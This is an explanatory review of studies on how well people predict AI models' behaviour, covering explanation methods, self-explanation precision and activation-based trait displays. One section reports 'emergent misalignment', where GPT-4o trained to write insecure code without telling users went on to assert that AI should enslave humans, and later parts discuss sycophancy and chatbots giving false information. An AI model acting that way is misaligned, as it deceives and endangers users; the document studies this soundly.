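Treating a model like a person can also help predict what it will do. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people answered 71% of the causal reasoning questions correctly on average, and the models showed similar patterns of error across categories of question. Expecting the models to struggle where people struggle would therefore have been a good starting point. The agreement was only moderate within a category, so this approach is less reliable for single questions.

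Inferring one ability from another is riskier. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. Some of the smaller models' abilities grouped together as human abilities do, but other abilities that people expect to go together were uncorrelated. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but fail to recognise examples of it. This is especially confusing because people would reasonably expect a student who gave the same definition to recognise a metaphor.

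One proposed explanation is that models generalise more by similarity of wording than by similarity of meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues this, citing the trouble that language models have had with negations and opposites. If changing one word reverses the meaning of a question, a person who reasons about meaning will predict a different answer, while the model may respond much as before. A person who used the shortcut of expecting the same answer again would then predict better, but might not know why.

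### Forecasts by researchers

An informal survey from 2025 suggests that specialists can also mispredict what models will do. Owain Evans and other researchers had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model also behaved badly on unrelated prompts, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

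Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the respondents did not know which were real. According to Evans's announcement, quoted in the blog post *On emergent misalignment*, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler. Evans later described the exercise to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, as "a little survey".

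The survey cannot provide a no-tool baseline because respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be given a Brier score. It was also about a change to a model's training, while most interfaces deal with changes to prompts or activations. But its design guards against hindsight bias. Several people online called the results obvious after they came out, and nobody could check whether those people would have predicted them. A test of an interface could use the same kind of mixed list, ask researchers for a probability for each result, and give only half of them access to the tool.

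## Experiments with highlighted inputs and written explanations

The controlled experiments that set the method for this field used models that estimate a price or sort inputs into two classes, where people's predictions are easy to score. Researchers later tested whether the explanations that language models write for their own answers help people predict what those models will do.

### A price model with its workings on show

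*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. For ordinary apartments, all four versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in how people behaved had to come from the display.

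The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the real price. The simulation error was |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u* is the person's guess at it.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model made smaller errors than the other groups on the ten ordinary apartments. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth of the New York level. People who saw the weights of the eight-fact model simulated it worse than any other group.

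Showing the two weights helped because people could use them to calculate the model's prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, plus a constant, so the test mainly shows that people could read the display. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model or its prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's prediction, and the researchers suspect that they had learned the weights and were using them.

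Being able to predict the model did not make people better at catching its mistakes. One apartment, invented for the study, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights gave estimates of their own that were closer to that price than those of participants who did not. The participants without the weights gave more reasonable prices, but they guessed too low a figure for the model's prediction. They seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, as a sensible buyer would.

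Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the apartment's unusual layout. In their fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again followed the inflated price more closely than those who didn't. There was no significant difference among participants who got the warning, or in the third experiment, where participants had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

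The finding about simulation is well supported, but it concerns a model small enough to show in full on a screen. Nobody could calculate a neural network's output by hand from a list of its weights, so an explanation of the network has to select or summarise information.

### Five explanation methods on two classifiers

Hase and Bansal compared five methods of explaining a model's predictions, using two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test with different data and a different method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

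In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's verdicts and then predicted its verdicts on new inputs from memory. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the verdicts on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the verdicts on edited inputs, first without an explanation of the original verdict and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people could not predict its verdicts well by judging the reviews themselves.

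The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns of results group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Method | What people saw | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five words or facts with weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
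| Anchor | A rule that nearly always gives this verdict | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that reverses the verdict | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

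Two results are clearly above zero: LIME on the income data and prototypes on the counterfactual test. LIME may have worked better on the income data than on film reviews because every person is described by the same few facts, so a weight learned from one case applies to the next. Two film reviews may share hardly any informative words.

Both results may be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold one would on average look significant even if every method were useless. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here, and neither LIME (p = 0.014) nor prototypes (p = 0.032) meets it. The prototype method is also a classifier itself, which compares each input with stored examples, so participants in that group were predicting a different model from the one the LIME group predicted. Their gain is evidence for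 building models that way, but little evidence about explaining a model that already exists.

Highlighting succeeded on one film-review question and failed on another. In the first, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The edited version kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with the milder "bothers", so a reader of the weights would expect another positive rating, which the model gave. After seeing LIME or prototype explanations, participants got 5 of 6 answers right, compared with 3 of 6 before.

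The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model rated it positive. The edit replaced several words, including "bittersweet" and "rich", and the rating became negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all five words it listed, three of which the edit changed, so its weights gave readers no reason to expect a reversal. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive rating very likely. The rule no longer applied once the edit removed that word, so it gave readers no basis for predicting the new rating. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must separate what was sufficient for a rating from what was necessary for it. People need to know what was necessary to predict the effect of an edit.

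Participants liked having more information and gave the composite display some of the highest ratings, averaging 4.5 out of 7 for film reviews and 5.1 for income. It did not clearly help them with either task. For film reviews, a rise in a person's rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

The film-review results fit the later finding by Arora and colleagues, described above, that LIME did not improve people's guesses about hotel reviews. Neither study found a clear gain from highlighting alone when the inputs were text.

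### Precision and generality

A language model can also explain its answers in sentences, which might include information that highlighting leaves out, such as a general rule. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced two measures for such explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

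The first measure, precision, is the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matches what the model does. The second, generality, is higher when those questions are more varied. If *h*(*x*′) is the answer a reader infers for a follow-up question *x*′, *M*(*x*′) is the model's answer, and the explanation implies an answer to *n* such questions, then:

precision = (number of questions where *h*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*′)) / *n*

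generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of the *n* questions)

Suppose the follow-up questions are about sparrows, robins, penguins and ostriches. The reader infers "yes" for all four, but the model answers "yes" for sparrows and robins and "no" for penguins and ostriches, so the precision is 50%. An explanation that said only that eagles can fly might have perfect precision, but it would apply to a narrow set of questions and so have low generality.

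Chen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, the model answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, for religious reasons. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

To measure precision with human judges, the researchers used StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge and a few steps of reasoning. AI models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up and, if so, which one. The judges first had to pass an exam, and the researchers told them to stick to the explanation where it was relevant and use common sense otherwise.

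Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. That is low for yes/no questions, where guessing gives about 50%. The researchers found no clear difference between explanations a model wrote before answering (chain-of-thought) and those it wrote to justify an answer it had already given, though they had expected chain-of-thought to do better. To check the measure, they made a model argue for answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

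Readers could not tell which explanations were precise by how convincing they seemed. The correlation between precision and plausibility ratings was between 0.01 and 0.02. Disagreement among the raters does not explain this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at nearly 0.4. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore leave the precision of those explanations unchanged.

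Precision does not measure uplift, however, because Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the model's answers without an explanation. We therefore can't tell how many of the correct inferences people would have made anyway. The measure also leaves out every question to which the explanation implies no answer. On StrategyQA, about 59% of the follow-up questions counted, even though the AI models had written them to be relevant. A reader who followed the explanation on those questions, with 80% precision, and tossed a coin on the others would be right about 68% of the time.

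### Longer answers

A prediction is easy to check against a yes/no answer, but most of what people ask chatbots for is longer, and nobody could predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split an explanation into small pieces of information. If GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, a reader can expect both in the model's summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of these pieces that appear in the new output.

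The researchers tried this on news summaries and on replies to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. Three students checked the results for each task.

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
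| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Medical explanations mention particular symptoms, so they apply to fewer new cases, and a small added detail can change the advice. In an example from the paper, the model might tell a user with chest pain during exercise to warm up and train less hard. If the user adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it, which an explanation of the first reply would not have helped anyone predict.

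Errors in splitting the explanations may account for part of the gap between the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo also did this step, and the students judged that it had split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones.

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the explanations help users predict summaries, but their experiment does not quite test that. The students made no predictions, because they ticked off the pieces they found in finished outputs. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, which matters because most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation.

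### Predicting a "robot" with and without its explanation

Hong and Roth supplied the missing comparison. Their 28 volunteers were university students with good English. Most used language models often, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of methods for explaining AI. In each trial, participants saw a yes/no question from StrategyQA, the answer of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence that they could work out the robot's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it and wrote a short reason. Hong and Roth stressed that participants should guess the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong. In a second phase, participants saw the same material again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

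The study used 50 starting questions and seven kinds of follow-up. AI models wrote three of the seven freely. The other four made a controlled change, and the paper illustrates each with an example:

- A presupposition flip changes an assumption behind the question. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president in a France without a king.
- Contextualisation adds a relevant fact. A question about whether an animal makes a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger.
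- Lexical substitution replaces a key term, so that a cheetah has to outrun a sports car instead of a car.
- Scalar adjustment changes a word of degree, as when "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?".

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.560 | 0.540 | −0.020 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.460 | 0.470 | +0.010 |
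| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.000 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.360 | 0.400 | +0.040 |
| Contextualisation | 0.760 | 0.820 | +0.060 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.760 | 0.800 | +0.040 |
| Scalar adjustment | 0.820 | 0.840 | +0.020 |
| Overall | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

Accuracy differs much more between rows than between columns. Without any explanation, people were right 76% to 82% of the time on three of the controlled changes. They probably did more than assume the answer would stay the same, since it did so for only about 60% to 65% of follow-ups of these kinds in the full set of questions. On presupposition flips, they were right less than half the time, with or without the explanation.

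In one of the flips, GPT-4 had first answered that you cannot replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The follow-up asked whether you could if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation for its first answer mentioned the different shapes and weights, which the modification removes. It also said that the game would damage the Oscars and that they exist to honour acting, which both still hold. A reader cannot tell from this explanation which reason the first answer depended on, so the follow-up answer is hard to predict.

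Confidence changed quite differently from accuracy. When people saw explanations, their average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". Their predictions with explanations were wrong 37% of the time.

### How much a two-point gain can show

Hong and Roth say that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for AI judges. For people, the evidence is thin. Each figure in the table rests on 100 judgements, so there were 700 in each phase, and a rise from 0.614 to 0.634 is about 14 more correct predictions. (The seven figures in the second column actually average 0.636, which would make it 15.) If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

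√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to +7 points. For contextualisation, the kind of question with the largest gain, it runs from about −5 to +17, so the table cannot show which kinds of question benefit most.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty in one respect. The same questions appeared in both phases, and comparing each prediction with its earlier version removes some of the noise. The significance of the gain then depends on how many predictions switched between right and wrong. A net gain of 14 would be significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 50 of the 700 had switched, for example if 32 improved and 18 got worse. Hong and Roth do not report how many switched. Some participants and some starting questions probably also gained more than others, which would widen the interval again. Hong and Roth acknowledge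 that their sample is small for detecting small effects. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a 2-point gain between two separate groups would require about 9,200 independent answers in each.

Another problem, which more participants would not solve, is that the explanation phase always came second. As in Hase and Bansal's study, no control group answered twice without explanations, so practice could account for the gain. The order could also have hidden a benefit if people stuck to their first answers to be consistent or got tired.

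The rise in confidence is too large to attribute to chance in the same way, but some of it could come from seeing familiar questions. The instructions may also have contributed. At one point they described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, when it was about the starting question, so anyone who took that literally would have had good reason to feel sure.

So the study's results are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm. They are hard to reconcile with a large benefit, such as 15 points, at least for these questions and for explanations from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

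### What participants wrote

The short reasons participants gave help explain why the average gain was so small. Hong and Roth describe four patterns. They chose the cases to illustrate these and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to predict the robot's answer about how many American students can count on lunch at school. Precision measures cases like this, where an explanation implies an answer and the model gives that answer.

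On near-paraphrases, as noted earlier, there was little left to gain, and participants wrote that the explanation merely supported their guess.

A third group of reasons came from questions that changed an important condition. In one example, about whether a dealer could afford a Boeing 737-800, the explanation depended on the phrase "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed the conditions, and the participant could no longer tell what the robot would answer. The explanation was of little use here because it did not cover what would happen if the condition failed. Anchor's rule about "bittersweet" had the same gap.

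Finally, some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. The detail was plausible but did not determine the robot's answer. When such cases offset those in which a stated criterion helps, the average barely changes, even though each explanation may have affected its reader.

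These reasons are limited evidence about how people think, because the guidelines had suggested several patterns in advance, including "same conditions, same answer". In the second phase, the guidelines also encouraged participants to quote the explanation, so participants who quoted it may have been following instructions.

Another experiment suggests that people misread how the steps of a model's reasoning fit together. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants read a model's reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended causally on which. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and none of them reached 50%. Even answers that a large majority agreed on were right only 40% of the time. The experiment did not measure uplift, because participants did not predict the model's answers to new questions. But someone who misjudges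 which step mattered will probably also be wrong about what happens when that step changes.

### An AI judge in place of the participants

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two AI judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by an average of about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 17. Taken at face value, these results mean that explanations are many times more useful to an AI than to a person.

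Most of that difference comes from the scoring. Participants had to choose "yes" or "no" each time, but the judges could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. With explanations, the share of questions the weaker judge attempted rose by about 31 points, which accounts for nearly all of its gain. On the questions they attempted, both judges became only about 2 to 3 points more accurate, which is close to the human result. This comparison is rough because the sets of attempted questions differ between the two phases, but the 30-point figure mainly reflects the judges answering more often. Similarly, participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

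Explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the robot's first answer. The effect was strongest when that answer was wrong and an AI model had written the follow-up. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations reduced the rate of repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth do not report the same measure for people.

The AI judges' predictions were a poor guide to any particular person's. The paper reports that the AI judge's predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, but these averages are for the weaker judge. The stronger judge's matched about 57% of the time in both phases. Two people answering yes/no questions by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Agreement also varied by type of question, from 30% for the weaker judge on presupposition flips to 82% on contextualisation.

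Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement on their version of the task, where GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But their judges worked out what an explanation logically implies, under rules meant to reduce differences of opinion, while Hong and Roth's participants had to guess what a robot would do and could draw on any ideas they had about robots. An AI can apply the same rules as a person without sharing the person's expectations. Mayne and colleagues also report that self-explanations help AI predictors, as does *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which leaves open how closely such results match the way people think.

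## Experiments with displays of a model's internal state

A display of internal state draws on a model's activations, which might reveal things that its replies do not. Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab have run two controlled studies of such displays, both about chatbot personality. In *Neural Transparency*, which first appeared in November 2025, 80 people designed a chatbot. In the follow-up, from May 2026, Karny and colleagues had 246 people talk to ready-made chatbots and tested a display that updated during the conversation. Both displays chart the chatbot's trait scores, whereas TalkTuner, the dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user.

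### Turning activations into a trait score

The researchers adapted the method from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. In *Neural Transparency* they applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For empathy, the steps were:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion, and the other asked for detachment.
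2. Llama answered 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 replies. One question was how it would support a close friend who had just lost their job.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy of each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers kept compassionate replies that scored above 50 and detached replies that scored below 50.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens in each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind. Subtracting the detached average from the compassionate average gave the direction *v*.
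5. To score a new system prompt, they took the activation *a* at its last token and calculated how far it extends along *v*:

*s* = *a*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²

The dot product *a*·*v* multiplies the matching numbers in *a* and *v* and adds up the results, and ‖*v*‖² is the dot product of *v* with itself.

This example uses activations of two numbers, although real ones contain thousands. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0.5) for the compassionate replies and (−2, −3.5) for the detached replies. Then *v* is (3, 4), and ‖*v*‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. If a user's system prompt produces the activation (2, 1), its score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.4.

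The raw scores had very different ranges for different traits, so the researchers rescaled them. They had Claude write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score these prompts produced, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest empathy score was 0.5, a user's prompt with a raw score of 0.4 gets 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the display shows 80% "empathetic" and 0% "unempathetic".

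The display is a sunburst chart, a wheel with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits by colour, with green for desirable, red for potentially harmful and grey for neutral. Each trait has a wedge in the outer ring, which extends further outward for higher scores.

The formula doesn't define what a score of zero means. In the example, the average compassionate reply scores 0.2 and the average detached reply scores −0.8. These two scores are always exactly 1 apart, because *v* is the difference between the average activations, but zero could fall anywhere. A chatbot exactly halfway between compassionate and detached would have the activation (−0.5, −1.5) and a score of −0.3. If the lowest score in the calibration was −1, the chart would show this chatbot as 30% unempathetic. Subtracting the midpoint's score from every result would fix the problem, but the formula doesn't include this step.

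### Checking the scores

To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the requested levels. They measured the fit with *R*², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for.

| Study and traits | *R*² |
|---|---|
| *Neural Transparency*: empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
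| *Neural Transparency*: sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| *Neural Transparency*: hallucination | 0.34 |
| Karny and colleagues: all six traits | 0.90 to 0.95 |

For the later study, Karny and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten levels and 100 prompts per trait. In both studies, the researchers took the scores from the network layer with the best average fit, so the figures slightly overstate the fit.

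A high *R*² means that the score goes up when someone asks the model for more of a trait. This links an instruction to an activation, but it is weak evidence of what the model does afterwards. The empathy score could rise when the model is told to be empathetic, and the model could still write a cold reply. *R*² also stays the same if a constant is added to every score, so it can't show whether zero is in the right place.

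Karny and colleagues also compared human labels of trait levels with the levels they had requested. This is a useful test of whether people perceive the requested trait, but it does not show whether the scores match the chatbot's behaviour in participants' later conversations.

The researchers also found that shorter prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Two users who want the same personality could therefore see different charts if one writes a longer prompt.

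Karny and colleagues call *v* "causally responsible" for a trait's expression, but subtracting averages cannot establish that. A direction may carry information without influencing what the model does, as in the earlier example of refusals. *Representation Without Control* (2026) also raises this possibility. Anthropic's steering experiments make the causal claim plausible for some traits.

### Predicting the personality of one's own chatbot

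Participants in *Neural Transparency* wrote a system prompt for a companion that would offer emotional support in difficult times. They then predicted its personality on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between two opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. After that, 42 participants saw the sunburst chart for their prompt and 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the companion and could change their prompt.

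The researchers split each of the eight scales into its two opposite traits, then excluded "toxic" because no chatbot had a positive score for it. Participants' predictions correlated with the chatbots' scores for all fifteen remaining traits (0.68 for empathy), but the average prediction was significantly too high or too low for eleven of them. Participants overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, truthful, honest, funny and casual their chatbots were, and underestimated how sycophantic, serious and formal they were. The largest error was 1.8 standard deviations, for "serious".

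In the MIT Media Lab interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn describes this as people having "incorrectly predicted its personality" on 11 of 15 traits. That description assumes that the score is the model's personality, which may not be true.

The participants and the researchers used different scales. Nobody told participants what 10 out of 10 meant, whereas on the researchers' scale a score of 1 meant the most extreme result from prompts that Claude had written to be extreme. Someone who gives an ordinary warm companion 8 out of 10 for empathy may therefore have an accurate idea of how it will behave, even if the two scores differ. The researchers also caution that the participants' scale had only five steps on each side of the middle, which may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

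A difference in measurement scales would shift the average error without changing the correlation. The results fit this explanation quite well. People who wrote more empathetic prompts, as measured by the score, expected more empathy, and they were much better at ranking empathy than at guessing its level.

The count of eleven also overstates the number of separate mistakes. "Honest" and "sycophantic" come from the same rating, so a person who overestimates one will tend to underestimate the other. The same applies to "funny" and "serious", and to "casual" and "formal".

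Some of the largest apparent errors involve the least reliable scores. Participants overestimated encouragement, honesty and truthfulness by about one standard deviation or more, and the scores for these traits come from the three directions with the lowest *R*². The finding that people underestimate sycophancy, which the interviewer asks Pataranutaporn about specifically, depends on a score with an *R*² below 0.6.

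### Trust without a test of accuracy

Participants made their trait predictions only once, before they saw the chart, so the predictions can't show whether it helped. Comparing them with the scores shows only how well people predicted without the chart. The paper reports no evidence that the display improved anticipation, but this refers to how well participants thought they could predict unintended behaviour, which was similar in both groups.

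The evidence that the display raised trust in the chatbot is fairly weak. After using the chatbot, the display group reported an average trust of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the control group, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46, p = .042). However, the display group had also been slightly more trusting before they saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ clearly between the groups (p = .44). Trust after the chat was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below the usual .05 threshold.

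People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But the two groups' chatbots had similar trait scores, so the group that saw the chart had not used it to give their chatbots different traits. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive companion give acceptable results.

One participant described the kind of benefit the researchers were hoping for. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, but the chart showed that the chatbot was not prioritizing them. "Then the bot presented false information," the participant wrote. This single case could be a coincidence, especially since the truthfulness score had the weakest validation of all the scores. Counting how often chatbots with low truthfulness scores go on to make false statements would be a good test.

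### Adding a display that follows the conversation

In the later study, Karny and colleagues asked participants for predictions while the display was on screen. The study covered six pairs of traits, including empathetic and unempathetic, toxic and respectful, and robotic and human-like. Each participant took part in two sessions, one with a system prompt for a formal, obedient assistant and one with a system prompt for a bold, independent character willing to play any role. Half the participants started with the assistant.

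In each session, participants read the system prompt and rated the six traits from −10 to +10. They then chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody had a chart in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- 81 people had no chart, only a list of the traits;
- 85 people had a static sunburst, which showed the scores for the system prompt and never changed;
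- 80 people had an updating sunburst, with a line of dots below it that showed how a chosen trait had moved from turn to turn.

The updating display also flashed when a trait changed, to draw attention to the largest shift since the previous turn.

The researchers divided each rating by 10 to put it on the trait scores' scale of −1 to +1, and calculated the root mean squared error over the six traits. They compared people's post-chat ratings with three versions of the trait score: its value at the start of the conversation, at the end, and averaged over all turns. The table shows the errors from the first session, when nobody had a chart.

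| Ratings compared with scores | Assistant | Role-player |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting, with the starting score | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After chatting, with the starting score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After chatting, with the average score | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After chatting, with the final score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.6 to 0.7 is large, equal to 6 or 7 points on the participants' scale. People also correctly said whether a trait's score was above or below zero only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

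Errors were higher after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Karny and colleagues conclude that talking to a chatbot gives people a misleading impression of its behaviour. But a conversation is also direct evidence of that behaviour, and most people can tell a respectful reply from a toxic one. People's ratings may have moved away from the score because the score was inaccurate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no other measure of how the chatbots behaved.

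### The size of the improvement

In the second session, people with either chart had lower error than people without one. The table gives the differences as effect sizes, where a negative number means less error.

| Ratings compared with scores | Either chart against none | Updating against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting, with the starting score | −0.49 | No clear difference |
| After chatting, with the starting score | −0.34 | No clear difference |
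| After chatting, with the final score | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| After chatting, with the average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |

The advantage of having a chart is unlikely to be due to chance, since all four comparisons had p-values of .013 or lower. It can't be due to practice either, because the control group also went through both sessions.

The advantage of the updating chart over the static one is less certain. It appeared on only one of four measures, with a p-value of .037, or .018 after adjusting for first-session scores. Correcting for four measures by dividing the 5% threshold by four gives .0125, and both p-values are above that. Karny and colleagues argue that the correction was unnecessary because they had planned the comparison, and that the average score is the natural standard for a judgement about a whole conversation. They also recommend preregistering future replications,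 which would settle in advance which measure counts.

Effect sizes don't show how much closer people's ratings came to the scores, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. In the first session, the errors for the two prompts before chatting differed by 0.06, with a *t* statistic of 2.72. With about 123 people per prompt, the standard deviation of people's errors was roughly:

0.06 / (2.72 × √(1/123 + 1/123)) ≈ 0.17

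An effect of 0.36 standard deviations therefore means that the error fell by about 0.06. On the scale from −10 to +10, people who had been off by 6 to 7 points were now off by about 6. The same calculation gives a reduction in error of about 0.03 for the static chart and about 0.09 for the updating chart.

The benefit after chatting was mostly in the role-player condition, where errors without the chart had been higher. This may be because a chart helps most when a chatbot's behaviour is hard to read. People's ratings of a bold character may also have been more extreme to begin with, and so had more room to shrink.

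In the control group, people's ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points out of 7 during the study (p = .046), and their trust rose by 0.27 points (p = .014). The groups with charts showed no such increase in self-rated ability. Karny and colleagues think the charts made people more aware of the limits of their understanding. This is plausible, but a direct comparison of the changes would be stronger evidence than a barely significant rise in one group and no clear rise in another. The result for trust is also hard to reconcile with *Neural Transparency*, where people with the chart ended up more trusting than the control group.

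### When the answer key is on the screen

The researchers graded people's ratings against the same scores that the sunburst chart displayed. Before the chat, the chart was next to the rating form and showed the starting scores, which served as the correct answers. After the chat, the form appeared inside the chat window, apparently with the chart still beside it.

Even if the scores had been random numbers, the chart groups would probably still have done better than the control group, because they had seen the scores that everyone was marked against. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could mislead users by lowering the amount of sycophancy that a display shows. Users who believed the false display would count as well calibrated by the experiment's measure.

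Karny and colleagues reply that rating a whole conversation is "an inherently integrative judgment". The chart never showed the average score as a number, so people had to combine what they had seen over many turns. The argument has some merit. Suppose a chatbot's empathy scores over five turns are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, which average 0.1. A person who copies either the first or the last score will be off by 0.5.

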